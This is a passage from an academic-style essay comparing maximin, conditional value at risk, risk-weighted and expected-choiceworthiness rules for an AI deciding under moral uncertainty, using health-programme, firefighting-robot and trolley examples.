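A designer who wants to keep maximin could instead exclude theories below a minimum credence. A minimum of 0.02 would exclude the consent theory, and maximin would pick A. But the abrupt change that Harsanyi objected to would still occur, now at 0.02 instead of zero. A theory just above the minimum could determine the choice, while one just below it would have no influence, and nobody can measure credences in moral theories precisely enough to tell the two apart.

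The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the theories. Suppose the AI's credence in the consent theory is 0.02 and the bar is 0.01, so the theory qualifies and maximin picks C. But the theory has four versions, which differ over whose consent counts in emergencies and agree about all three health programmes. If the designer lists these separately, each with a credence of 0.005, none qualifies and maximin picks A. A designer can therefore exclude a theory by splitting it, or include several minor theories by grouping them under one name.

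If an AI ignores moral theories whose credence is below some threshold, dividing its credence finely enough can exclude every theory. For example, an AI that divided its credence equally among 200 theories would give each 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would exclude them all. Pruss (2022) makes the same point about ignoring improbable outcomes, using a free game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number picked at random from −1 to some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but every possible result is so improbable that someone who ignored such results would have nothing left to consider.

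Ignoring improbable possibilities can also mean ignoring serious dangers. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes a high overall risk of human extinction that is split among so many specific causes that each is improbable enough to ignore. Similarly, an AI might be fairly confident that an act is seriously wrong but unsure which of fifty theories explains why, so it could dismiss each theory as too improbable.

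Maximin without a bar avoids the problem when the versions give identical scores, which is an advantage over a vote with one ballot per theory. In the health example, A would win such a vote by two to one, but C would win by three to two if the consent theory split into three versions. Weighting the votes by credence would also prevent this. Versions that give different scores can still change maximin's choice. For example, if one version scores C at 5, maximin drops C. The more finely an AI divides its theories, the more likely it is to include a very pessimistic one.

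A better bar would count credence instead of theories. For each option, the AI could set aside the lowest scores until it had removed a fixed amount of credence, then judge the option by the lowest score left. Removing 0.01 in the original example would set aside every consent score, so the AI would pick A. Splitting a theory would make no difference, as long as the AI could remove part of a theory's credence. Splitting can change the k-trimmed mean of Szabo and colleagues, because it drops only whole theories. With k at 0.1, the trimmed mean keeps a lowest-scoring theory that has a credence of 0.15, but if that theory is split into three equal versions, two of them are dropped.

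Philosophers who study improbable outcomes have a similar method called tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes if they are improbable enough. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* notes that this method avoids the problem of fine division, and that an improbable extinction would probably still count if better and worse outcomes were both likely enough. When the method is applied to moral theories, an improbable theory keeps its influence if its scores lie in the middle, as the third theory's did under the median.

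Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise method of ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to new fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences. A trimmed mean gives each option one number, so it can't produce circular preferences within a single list of options. But it can still produce fanatical verdicts, because a theory with slightly more credence than the trimmed amount can take control.

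Any bar also assumes that each theory has a single credence. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should vary with the situation and even between options. They imagine the robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade, where it can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot can't predict well in the time it has. So they would lower its credence in utilitarianism when it assesses saving the insulin, but not when it assesses saving the patient. They conclude that the deontological verdict should take precedence here even if most people prefer utilitarianism, so control by a less popular theory is not always a fault.

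When credences vary between options, maximising the expected score can pick an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory scores the left room 90 and the right room 80, and another scores them 20 and 10. If the first theory's credence is 0.1 for the left room and 0.5 for the right, the expected scores are 27 and 45, so the right room wins although both theories favour the left. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules violates weak Pareto in this way. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Maximin avoids the problem because it ignores credences. It picks the left room, whose worst score is 20, over the right room, whose worst score is 10. But if maximin counts only theories that meet a minimum credence, the second theory might count for the left room and not for the right. The worst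 scores would then be 20 for the left room and 80 for the right, and maximin would pick the right.

### Averaging over the worst part of the credence

Setting aside the lowest scores has the drawback that the AI ignores how low they are. In the last version of the health example, A's consent score could fall from 10 to minus a million without affecting the choice. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, keeps those scores and averages them with the next lowest. The designer chooses a fraction α between 0 and 1, and the AI judges each option by its average score over the worst α of its credence:

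$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_{q}\sum_{t \in T} q(t)\,t(a), \qquad 0 \le q(t) \le c(t),\quad \sum_{t \in T} q(t) = \alpha$$

Here q(t) is the part of theory t's credence that falls in the worst α. The AI adds up credence, starting with the theory that scores the option lowest and using all of each theory's credence before moving up to the next, until the total reaches α.

When α is 0.1, the worst tenth of the probability for programme A consists of 0.01 from the consent theory and 0.09 from the priority theory. The average over that tenth is (0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 60) / 0.1 = 55. The table shows the results for several values of α.

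| α | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 49.8 | 38.0 | A |
| 0.1 | 55 | 48 | 34.7 | A |
| 0.02 | 35 | 40 | 33.5 | B |
| 0.01 or less | 10 | 30 | 32 | C |

The rule maximises expected choiceworthiness when α is 1 and agrees with maximin when α is no higher than the consent theory's credence. Between those values, an improbable theory has more influence than its credence alone would give it, but only up to a limit. With α at 0.1, the consent theory's credence of 0.01 counts as 0.1. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives an example with the same α, in which a 5 per cent chance of dying makes up half of the worst tenth of outcomes and so counts as 50 per cent.

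The rule multiplies a theory's credence by at most 1/α. It is therefore a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, in which the set of reasonable credences contains every distribution within this limit.

This makes the AI's choice depend on its credences again. With α at 0.1, B overtakes A when the credence in the consent theory exceeds about 0.033, and C overtakes B at about 0.088. Under expected choiceworthiness, the thresholds are about 0.58 and 0.86. At a credence of one in a billion, the consent theory has practically no effect. Splitting it into identical versions makes no difference.

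But conditional value at risk does not prevent fanaticism. With α at 0.1, the robot's scores are −1,000.9 for the left room and −101.8 for the right, so it still goes right. It would keep doing so until its credence in the deontological theory fell below about 1 in 90,000, compared with 1 in 9,000 under expected choiceworthiness. The rule is Pascalian by Szabo and colleagues' definition, because a theory with low enough scores and large enough stakes can decide the choice however small the robot's credence in it. As with maximin, optimistic theories have much less influence. The theory that scored the rooms 1,000 and 2,000 would have no effect, because neither score would fall in the worst tenth.

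A designer could combine the two remedies by discarding the worst 0.01 of the credence for each option and averaging over the next 0.1. The robot would then go left. But if its credence in the deontological theory rose to 0.02, half of that credence would remain, and the robot would go right again. The designer would have to decide how improbable a theory must be before the robot ignores it, even when that theory condemns an act as monstrous.

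## Does the rule stay consistent when chance and learning enter?

So far each programme has had one fixed score on each theory. In practice an AI rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, and it can also deliberately choose at random. "Worst case" can then mean either the lowest expected score on any theory or the lowest score once the outcome is known. Suppose two theories share a common scale. Option X scores 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, written (10, 0), and option Y scores (0, 10). If the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between X and Y, the expected score is 5 on both theories, but the result scores 0 on one of them however the coin lands.

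Economists call a judgement made before chance has done its work *ex ante*, and one made afterwards *ex post*. Ex ante maximin works out an option's expected score on each theory and takes the lowest. Ex post maximin takes the lowest score of each possible outcome and then averages. If x is the uncertain outcome of option a, the two rules are

$$\text{ex ante: } \arg\max_{a}\,\min_{t}\,\mathbb{E}[t(x)\mid a] \qquad\qquad \text{ex post: } \arg\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{t} t(x)\mid a\big]$$

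The table adds a safe compromise, Z.

| Choice | Expected scores | Ex ante value | Ex post value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Y | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Z | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

Ex ante maximin tosses the coin. Ex post maximin picks Z, although the toss has a higher expected score on both theories.

Tossing a coin doesn't always help. In the health example, every programme scores lowest on the consent theory, so no lottery can beat C. But if every theory's scores run from 0 to 1, a toss between A and C has an expected score of 0.5 on all three theories, while B's lowest score is 0.20. Ex ante maximin then ranks a toss between the two extreme programmes above B, the one in the middle.

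*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) models a cautious agent as playing against a bookie who picks the probabilities either before or after the agent observes anything. In the coin case, ex ante maximin guards against a bookie who must pick the true theory before the toss, and ex post maximin against one who picks it after seeing how the coin lands. Moral truth doesn't depend on a coin, so the ex ante rule makes more sense for an AI that is unsure which theory is right. Milnor's case for maximin also relies on the ex ante rule, because his convexity condition treats a coin toss as equivalent to its expected scores.

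### Who deserves a fair chance?

When the scores belong to people, the toss may have value in itself. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, discuss an example from the economist Peter Diamond (1967). A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to one of them or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Either way, one citizen gets the good and the other gets nothing, so Harsanyi's utilitarianism ranks the two policies equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both citizens a chance.

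Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nature has already held a lottery. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the accidents of birth and personal history that decide who needs what. If lotteries made things fairer, he argued, the government should use genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes at random, which hardly anyone would call an improvement. Epstein and Segal agree that the government shouldn't do this. Under their principle, society should toss a coin only when it is indifferent between the two results, and after nature's lottery it may no longer be indifferent. They also argue that, in practice, lotteries leave less room for prejudice and corruption. A judge made this point at the trial of Holmes, a sailor who had helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841, and held that the crew should have drawn lots.

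Equal chances can lead to very unequal results. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, compares two prospects for Jocelyn and Kit. In the first, one of them gets 1 and the other gets 0, depending on the state. In the second, both get 1 or both get 0. If the two states are equally likely, each person has the same chances under both prospects, so ex ante maximin ranks them equally. Ex post maximin ranks the second higher because the lowest outcome averages 0.5 rather than 0, and many egalitarians would agree with that ranking.

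Neither kind of fairness matters between theories, because theories have no claim to fair treatment. An AI could therefore toss a coin between X and Y only to hedge, and it is no longer hedged once the coin has landed.

### Why the agent wants to toss again

Preferring the toss violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires two options to keep their ranking when each is mixed in the same way with a third. The AI prefers Z to Y because Z's lowest score is 3 and Y's is 0. If a coin toss gives X on heads and Y on tails, the expected scores are (5, 5). If tails gives Z instead, they are (6.5, 1.5). The AI now prefers the mixture with Y, because Y does well where X does badly.

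Ex post maximin satisfies independence because it maximises the expected value of one number, the outcome's lowest score. But in the table, it rejects a gamble with a higher expected score on every theory. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem implies, roughly, that only a weighted sum of the theories' scores satisfies independence and avoids this fault.

The violation causes trouble as soon as the AI acts in steps. Suppose it tosses the coin and gets heads, so its plan is to take X. But X's lowest score is 0 and a new toss is worth 5, so the AI tosses again. As Epstein and Segal note, it would toss forever and never choose. It would keep tossing even if each toss lowered its score by a hundredth of a point.

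Suppose the AI may toss the coin only once. After heads it prefers Z to X, and after tails it prefers Z to Y, so it chooses Z either way and scores 3 on both theories. Keeping to its plan would have given it an expected score of 5 on both.

Gustafsson (2022), in a book on money pumps, uses sequences of choices like these to defend each axiom of expected utility theory. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues, however, that an agent's behaviour in such sequences does not show it to be irrational if its attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what it ultimately cares about. This is a good defence of a government that cares about giving its citizens equal chances, but a weak one for an AI that adopted maximin only as insurance against picking the wrong theory, because that AI has just lost 2 points on every theory it considers possible.

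### What does consistency cost?

The AI could choose a whole policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, and then stick to it. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) choose this way. They consider a set of possible evaluators and, without averaging over them, pick the policy whose worst value across the set is highest. In the coin example, such an agent takes X after heads and doesn't toss again.

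The drawback is that the AI must do something it would now reject if it chose afresh. After heads, Z would guarantee 3 on both theories, while X scores 0 on one. If the city asked why the AI took X, the AI could only answer that it would have taken Y if the coin had landed tails.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson think that this answer is good enough in Diamond's case. Tossing again after the first citizen wins would undo the fairness of the first toss, because the second citizen would have had a three-quarters chance overall and the first only a quarter. They do not extend the answer to agents who are averse to unknown probabilities, because sticking to the plan preserves no similar benefit for them. These agents should instead foresee what they will later choose and plan around it. The AI would then foresee that it will take Z after any toss, so it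 would value the toss at 3 instead of 5.

A second way to keep to the plan, without storing it, is to judge every choice from a fixed starting point. After heads, the AI does what would have seemed best for that outcome before the toss. Tossing again would give overall chances of a quarter for X and three quarters for Y, with expected scores of (2.5, 7.5), so the AI takes X.

The result now depends on the starting point, because any chance event after it can count as compensation for whoever lost. An AI that judged the city's residents from a point before their birth could say that they all had the same prospects, and so do nothing for those who fared badly. This is Harsanyi's natural lottery again. Epstein and Segal's theory doesn't specify the starting time. A later start avoids the problem, but the AI can't learn anything new from what it already takes as given at that point.

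Epstein and Segal change how the agent updates its preferences. After each chance event, the agent ranks its remaining options by how good each would have been as part of the original lottery, including the branch that did not happen. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Society maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7.

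Once the first person has won the health, society would like to give the loser all the money, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If it had planned to do so from the start, each person's expected utility would have been only 6.5. The modified rule replaces the product u₁u₂ with

$$u_1u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2$$

The extra terms come from the branch in which the other person won, where the utilities would have been 2 and 12. Equal money now scores 172 and giving it all to the loser scores 156, so society keeps to its plan.

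The loser gets less weight after the toss because she already had her chance to win. This is defensible when the rule weighs people, but odd when it weighs theories, because the AI would give a theory less weight after an unlucky toss that provided no evidence about whether the theory is true. The AI would also need an accurate record of everything that might have happened. Two AIs with the same options and the same information about the future could choose differently because of past events that could have happened but didn't.

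The AI could also become consistent by changing its set of probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) reports that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that maximin over a set of probability distributions is consistent over time only if the set is *rectangular*. Roughly, the agent must allow its probabilities after one observation to vary independently of its probabilities after another. In the coin example, the AI would have to take seriously the possibility that the coin determines which theory is true, with the second true if it lands heads and the first if it lands tails. The toss would then have a lowest expected score of 0, just as it does ex post.

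### Can a maximin agent learn?

Ex ante maximin can take account of evidence without credences in the theories. Suppose X now scores (5, 0) and Y scores (0, 5), half their earlier stakes, while Z still scores (3, 3). Tossing a coin between X and Y has an expected score of only 2.5 under either theory, so the AI would choose Z. But suppose it can first make an observation that points to the right theory 75 per cent of the time, whichever theory that is. If it then takes X when the observation points to the first theory and Y when it points to the second, its expected score is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever theory is right. This is more than the 3 it would get from the safe compromise, Z, so under ex ante maximin the AI would follow the evidence.

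This resembles classical statistics, where a procedure is judged by its performance under each hypothesis, without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses. The AI still needs to know how reliable the evidence is. Following the evidence beats Z only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If its reliability might be as low as 50 per cent, the lowest expected score from following it falls to 2.5 and the AI goes back to Z.

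The result also depends on the AI sticking to its policy. After an observation that favours the first theory, X still scores 0 if the second theory is true, so an AI that applied maximin afresh would take Z. Updating wouldn't help an AI that started out allowing every credence from 0 to 1, because tripling the odds on the first theory, as the evidence does, leaves that range unchanged. An AI with a narrower range can learn step by step. If every credence it allowed in each theory was above a third, then after the observation its credence in the favoured theory is above 0.6, and acting on the evidence beats Z. An AI using ex post maximin never learns in this example, because an outcome's lowest score is the same whatever the AI has observed.

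Sometimes information makes you more uncertain. Grünwald and Halpern describe an example from the statistician Peter Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is a half. After seeing the first toss, you can only say that it is between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*.

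Dilation can make a maximin agent reject a good option. With the original stakes, X scores (10, 0). If the AI has a credence of exactly 0.5 in each theory, X has an expected score of 5 and beats Z. An adviser offers to name the theory she believes in. She is equally likely to name either, and the AI has no idea whether she is always right, always wrong or something in between. Whichever theory she names, the AI's credence in the first theory could then be anything from 0 to 1. X's lowest expected score drops to 0, so the AI takes Z. Hearing her answer therefore lowers the AI's expected score by 2 points. The AI can foresee this, so it would pay her to keep quiet.

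Bradley and Stefánsson defend some refusals of this kind. Someone who uses a coin to be fair should decide who wins on heads before seeing how it landed. An AI trying to find out which theory is right doesn't have this reason to refuse information. The remedy is again to choose a whole policy in advance. The best policy here is to take X and ignore the adviser. Grünwald and Halpern identify conditions under which ignoring an observation is the best response to it. Free information can harm an AI that updates every distribution in its set and then applies maximin again, but it can't harm one that keeps to a policy chosen in advance, since ignoring the information is always one of the available policies.

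### Judging a plan in hindsight

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) handles several theories and uncertain outcomes differently. It builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which means imagining looking back on a decision from each way it might turn out. For example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it may later regret passing up the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has no reason for regret, because the risk was worth taking at the time.

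In their planner, a theory supports an objection to one plan's outcome if another plan had a better expected score beforehand and could have led to a better outcome by that theory's standard. The planner weights each objection by the probability of the outcome it applies to, adds up the weighted objections across theories, and chooses the plan with the smallest total. Designers can also rank the theories so that a higher theory blocks objections from lower ones.

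Kolker and colleagues tested it on a standard dilemma. Hal has lost his insulin and may die before a delivery arrives in 200 minutes. His neighbour Carla has some, but taking it would put her at risk. The planner was first given two equally ranked theories, one that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's. It chose for Hal to take the insulin, with a total of 0.109. The total was above zero probably because Hal might take the insulin and die anyway. Adding a theory that forbids stealing raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the choice. When Carla's welfare ranked first, the planner chose for Hal to wait at home.

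The method compares scores only within each theory, so it needs no common scale, but it ignores how strong an objection is. In the health example it would pick A, which faces an objection only under the consent theory, and it would still pick A if the consent score fell to minus a million. It also gives no special weight to compromise. Z faces an objection under both theories, since each ranks one of the extremes higher, so Z does no better than X or Y.

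Kolker and colleagues avoid the problem of repeated tosses by excluding random plans, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Their planner also treats the list of theories and their ranking as fixed, so it doesn't learn which theory is right. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, so they recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

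## Does maximising expected value do better?

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness has no reason to keep tossing coins. Suppose it has equal credence in the two theories of the coin example, where option X scores (10, 0), option Y scores (0, 10) and the safe option Z scores (3, 3). Both before and after the toss, X has an expected score of 5 and Z has an expected score of 3, so if the coin lands on X, the agent takes X. It needs no stored plan, and free information never lowers its expected score. However, it needs credences and a common unit for the theories' scores, and a theory with enough at stake can still outweigh all the others.

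### Is moral doubt like any other doubt?

The simplest argument for maximising expected value is that it is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat uncertainty about morality differently. One possible reason is that moral truths seem to be necessary truths, so a false theory never had any chance of being true. They reply that chance plays no part in whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still give this a probability of 0.1 and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is.

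In another of their examples, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that eating a person would be wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she might have to work hard to classify hers before she could decide, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

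This is a good argument for using one rule for both kinds of doubt, but it doesn't show which rule. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and say that if a risk-averse rule is right for facts, it is right for morality too. Someone who used maximin for everything would therefore be consistent, but she would have to turn down Harsanyi's job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Anyone who wants maximin for moral theories but not for air travel needs a relevant difference between them. The most likely one is that moral theories have no reliable probabilities. But some factual questions have none either, so this is a reason for caution wherever reliable probabilities are missing, not only in morality.

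### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published a more formal argument in 1955, about how a society should combine the welfare of its members. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, apply his theorem to moral theories. It has three premises about lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes:

- Each theory's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so it follows the expected value of some scoring function t.
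- The agent's own ranking satisfies the same axioms, so it follows the expected value of some function U.
- If every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the agent.

It follows that the agent's function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions, plus a constant:

$$U(x) = k + \sum_{t \in T} w_t\, t(x), \qquad w_t \ge 0$$

To see why, write each lottery as a list of its expected scores, such as (5, 5). If two lotteries have the same list, every theory scores them equally, so by the third premise the agent is indifferent between them. The agent's value for a lottery therefore depends only on its list. By the second premise, the value of a fair coin toss between two lotteries is halfway between their values. The list for the toss is also halfway between their lists, and the same reasoning applies to other odds. Only a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant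 meets this condition for every mixture. The third premise also rules out negative weights, because with a negative weight the agent could rank a lottery lower for scoring higher on one theory and the same on the rest.

Maximin must violate one of the premises, and which one depends on the version. Ex ante maximin violates the second, because it ranks a coin toss between X and Y above both X and Y. Ex post maximin violates the third, because it ranks the toss below a certain option scoring (5, 5), although both theories rate the toss and the certain option equally.

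A defender of ex ante maximin must therefore reject the independence axiom for the agent, which is harder to justify for theories than for people. A defender could also attack the first premise. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Nick Bostrom objected that, according to many moral theories, it is wrong to always maximise expected utility. If so, the theorem doesn't apply to those theories, but that doesn't support maximin.

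The theorem also does not determine the weights. Expected choiceworthiness uses the agent's credences as weights. Hänni and Popper point out that following the most probable theory and ignoring the rest also satisfies the theorem, because it gives that theory a weight of 1 and the others 0. Even maximin's choice of programme C in the health example fits some set of weights, such as 0.9 for the consent theory and 0.05 for each of the others.

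The theorem requires one set of weights to fit all the decisions an agent makes with the same credences. Maximin fails this test in the coin example because no positive weights fit both of its choices. It picks Z over X, which fits only if the second theory has at least 7/3 times the weight of the first, and Z over Y, which fits only if the first has at least 7/3 times the weight of the second.

### When do the two rules disagree?

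Many philosophers defend expected choiceworthiness with a type of example named after the philosopher Frank Jackson. Here is one with two equally likely theories:

| Option | First theory (0.5) | Second theory (0.5) | Lowest score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | −100 | −100 | −45 |
| Q | −100 | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

R seems clearly right, although neither theory ranks it first. In MacAskill and colleagues' version, Susan is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is slightly wrong either way, and each of the others is either permissible or extremely wrong. She should choose the slightly wrong option, even though she is certain that it is wrong. An agent that follows its favourite theory will never choose such an option, and neither will one that picks whatever is most likely to be permissible.

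Jackson cases refute both of those rules, but they don't favour expected choiceworthiness over maximin, because maximin also picks R. To separate the two, suppose the only alternative to R scores 100 on the first theory and 8 on the second. Its expected choiceworthiness is 54, against 9 for R. Maximin still picks R, giving up 91 points on one theory to avoid losing one point on an equally probable theory. Neither option is catastrophic on either theory, and the agent's credences are not in doubt. I think this is the clearest kind of case against maximin over theories.

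A more realistic case is the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give away much of their income to fight poverty. Suppose you doubt this, and think that if Singer is wrong, it would be slightly better to spend the money on yourself and your family. Using a 2016 estimate, MacAskill and colleagues put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to refuse to pay that much to spare a drowning child even a one in ten chance of death, but are much less sure about one in a hundred. So at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times.

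Under expected choiceworthiness, you should then give if your credence in Singer's view is at least 0.1, and may keep the money if it is below 0.01. MacAskill and colleagues call this calculation very rough, but it makes the answer depend on how good Singer's argument is. Under maximin, you must give as long as Singer's view stays in the candidate set.

### What can stop a high-stakes theory?

Credences limit a theory's influence only if its stakes are not too large. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives this example:

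| Option | Moderate theory (0.99999) | Fanatical theory (0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |

The agent picks the second option despite being almost certain that the first is better. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises when facts are uncertain, so the best solution to that problem will probably work for moral theories too. Baker reviews the available solutions and finds none that clearly works for moral theories.

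One solution is to limit how good or bad anything can be. An agent might accept such a limit for its own preferences, but it can't impose one on moral theories. According to total utilitarianism, each additional happy person adds as much value as the last, so the theory's scores have no upper limit. An agent with any credence in that theory has to account for those scores.

The agent could instead compress every score before averaging. Baker's example is the function

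$$U(x) = 100 \tanh(x/100)$$

which barely changes small scores and never goes above 100 or below −100. The first option in the table then has an expected value of 9.97 and the second has 5, so the agent picks the first. But compression also hides differences that should count. Suppose one option scores 100,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.49, another scores 10,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.51, and each scores 0 on the other theory. The first looks much better, but after compression both high scores are about 100, so the agent picks the second.

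Compressing very negative scores works against the purpose of maximin, which is to guard against the worst outcomes. The firefighting robot's deontological theory scored the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Compression turns both scores into about −100, and the robot goes left. The fanatical theory no longer dictates the choice, but the robot now hardly distinguishes a grave wrong from one ten times worse.

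Baker adds that an agent that is unsure about morality should also be unsure whether to compress. If it averages over the two decision rules, the fanatical theory can dominate again, because increasing that theory's scores raises the stakes under the uncompressed rule but barely changes them under the compressed one. Baker leaves open the possibility that an agent should follow the correct decision rule even if it doesn't know which rule is correct, which would avoid this problem.

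Another solution is to ignore theories that the agent knows to be false. This might work against a stranger who promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet. It is less useful for ethics, because few people can claim to know that every absolute prohibition is mistaken. Baker also considers "amplified" theories, which give the same verdicts as a familiar theory, based on the same explanations, but multiply all its scores by, say, a million. Since the two theories have so much in common, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the amplified one is false.

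Amplified theories are a problem for maximin as well. If the status quo scores zero, amplifying a theory lowers its score for every option it ranks below the status quo. With no limit on the multiplier, a theory that ranks an option only slightly below the status quo could determine that option's worst-case score.

Rescaling the theories to give them equal influence prevents fanaticism, but Baker thinks its drawbacks outweigh this benefit. An agent might divide its credence equally between Singer's view and Dudeism, a mock religion that is based on the film *The Big Lebowski* and teaches people to take it easy. Far more is at stake if Singer is right, so the agent should put most of its effort into helping others. After rescaling, it has as much reason to spend its time bowling.

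Theories that allow no trade-offs can also leave expected choiceworthiness undefined, because they assign infinite scores. Baker considers comparing options by their chance of infinite good minus their chance of infinite harm. An agent following this rule would accept almost certain, enormous but finite suffering for a slightly better chance of infinite good. A richer number system can make the sums well defined, but theories with infinite stakes still dominate them.

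Baker concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness looks significantly less plausible compared with rivals that are not fanatical, such as following one's favourite theory. Maximin is not one of those rivals, because an improbable theory can determine its choice even without large stakes. Fanaticism is therefore a reason to limit or replace averaging, but not to replace it with maximin.

### Averaging with more caution

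Some rules keep the agent's credences but give more weight to bad outcomes. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts with an option's lowest score. It then adds the difference between each score and the next higher one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the higher score. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth 2.5 instead of 5.

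Programme A in the health example scores 10, 60 and 90 on theories with credences of 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. With r(p) = p², its value is 10 + 0.99² × 50 + 0.60² × 30 = 69.8. B's value is 49.6 and C's is 36.7, so the ranking is the same as under expected choiceworthiness. Raising p to higher powers makes the agent more cautious, and in the limit it follows maximin. B overtakes A only when the power reaches about 40, and C overtakes B at about 213. Choosing C, as maximin does, therefore requires more caution than almost anyone would defend for ordinary risks.

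This rule doesn't stop fanaticism either. Baker points out that a large enough score will still dominate unless r(p) drops to zero for small probabilities, which brings back the problems of ignoring them. Like ex ante maximin, the rule also violates independence. Any rule other than a weighted sum breaks one of Harsanyi's premises, so the theorem counts against moderate caution as well as extreme caution. Someone who thinks moderate caution is obviously reasonable may take this as evidence against the premises.

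How cautious a machine should be may depend on whom it acts for. *Risk imposition by artificial agents* argues that a machine standing in for an individual user should share the risk aversion that people often show in such situations, or at least let the user choose how risk-averse it is. There is less reason for caution if the machine stands in for someone at a higher level, such as the designer of a whole fleet, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over thousands of similar journeys. But if every machine in the fleet relies on the same false moral theory, they all make the same mistake, so a large number of decisions is no reason to be less cautious about moral error.

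### Expected choiceworthiness in machines

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that designers should build machines to be uncertain about morality. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, report two of his reasons. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and with so many competing positions, any single theory is unlikely to be right. These are reasons to use several theories, and they support maximin as much as averaging. Bogosian's procedure has four steps:

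1. Merge the theories whose scores are comparable, using a credence-weighted average.
2. For a theory that only ranks options, score each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it. With three options the scores are 2, 0 and −2.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply the results by the credences and add them up.

The earliest experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* tested agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent steps on a switch, which sends it towards a bystander instead. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, and the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Ecoffet and Lehman could have trained the agent on the sum of the two theories' scores, weighted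 by credence in each theory, but they doubted that the scores were on the same scale, so they tried two voting methods.

In the first, called Nash voting, each theory receives the same total number of votes to cast for or against actions, and its votes count in proportion to its credence. The theories learned to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always determined the action, whether the switch would save two people or many more. The stakes mattered somewhat when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, because a theory could then benefit from saving votes for the second.

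Another version added the option of pushing a large man in front of the trolley:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

The trolley case with ten people on the track is close to a Jackson case. With equal credence in the two theories, diverting the trolley has both the highest expected score (−1.5) and the highest minimum (−2). But Nash voting almost never chose it, because neither theory ranked it first.

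The second method, variance voting, takes each theory's actual preferences, rescales them to equal variance, and maximises their credence-weighted sum. It chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. Its weakness is that adding a "doomsday" option, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, often changed the agent's choice from using the switch to doing nothing. This happened even though doomsday is never the best option under either theory.

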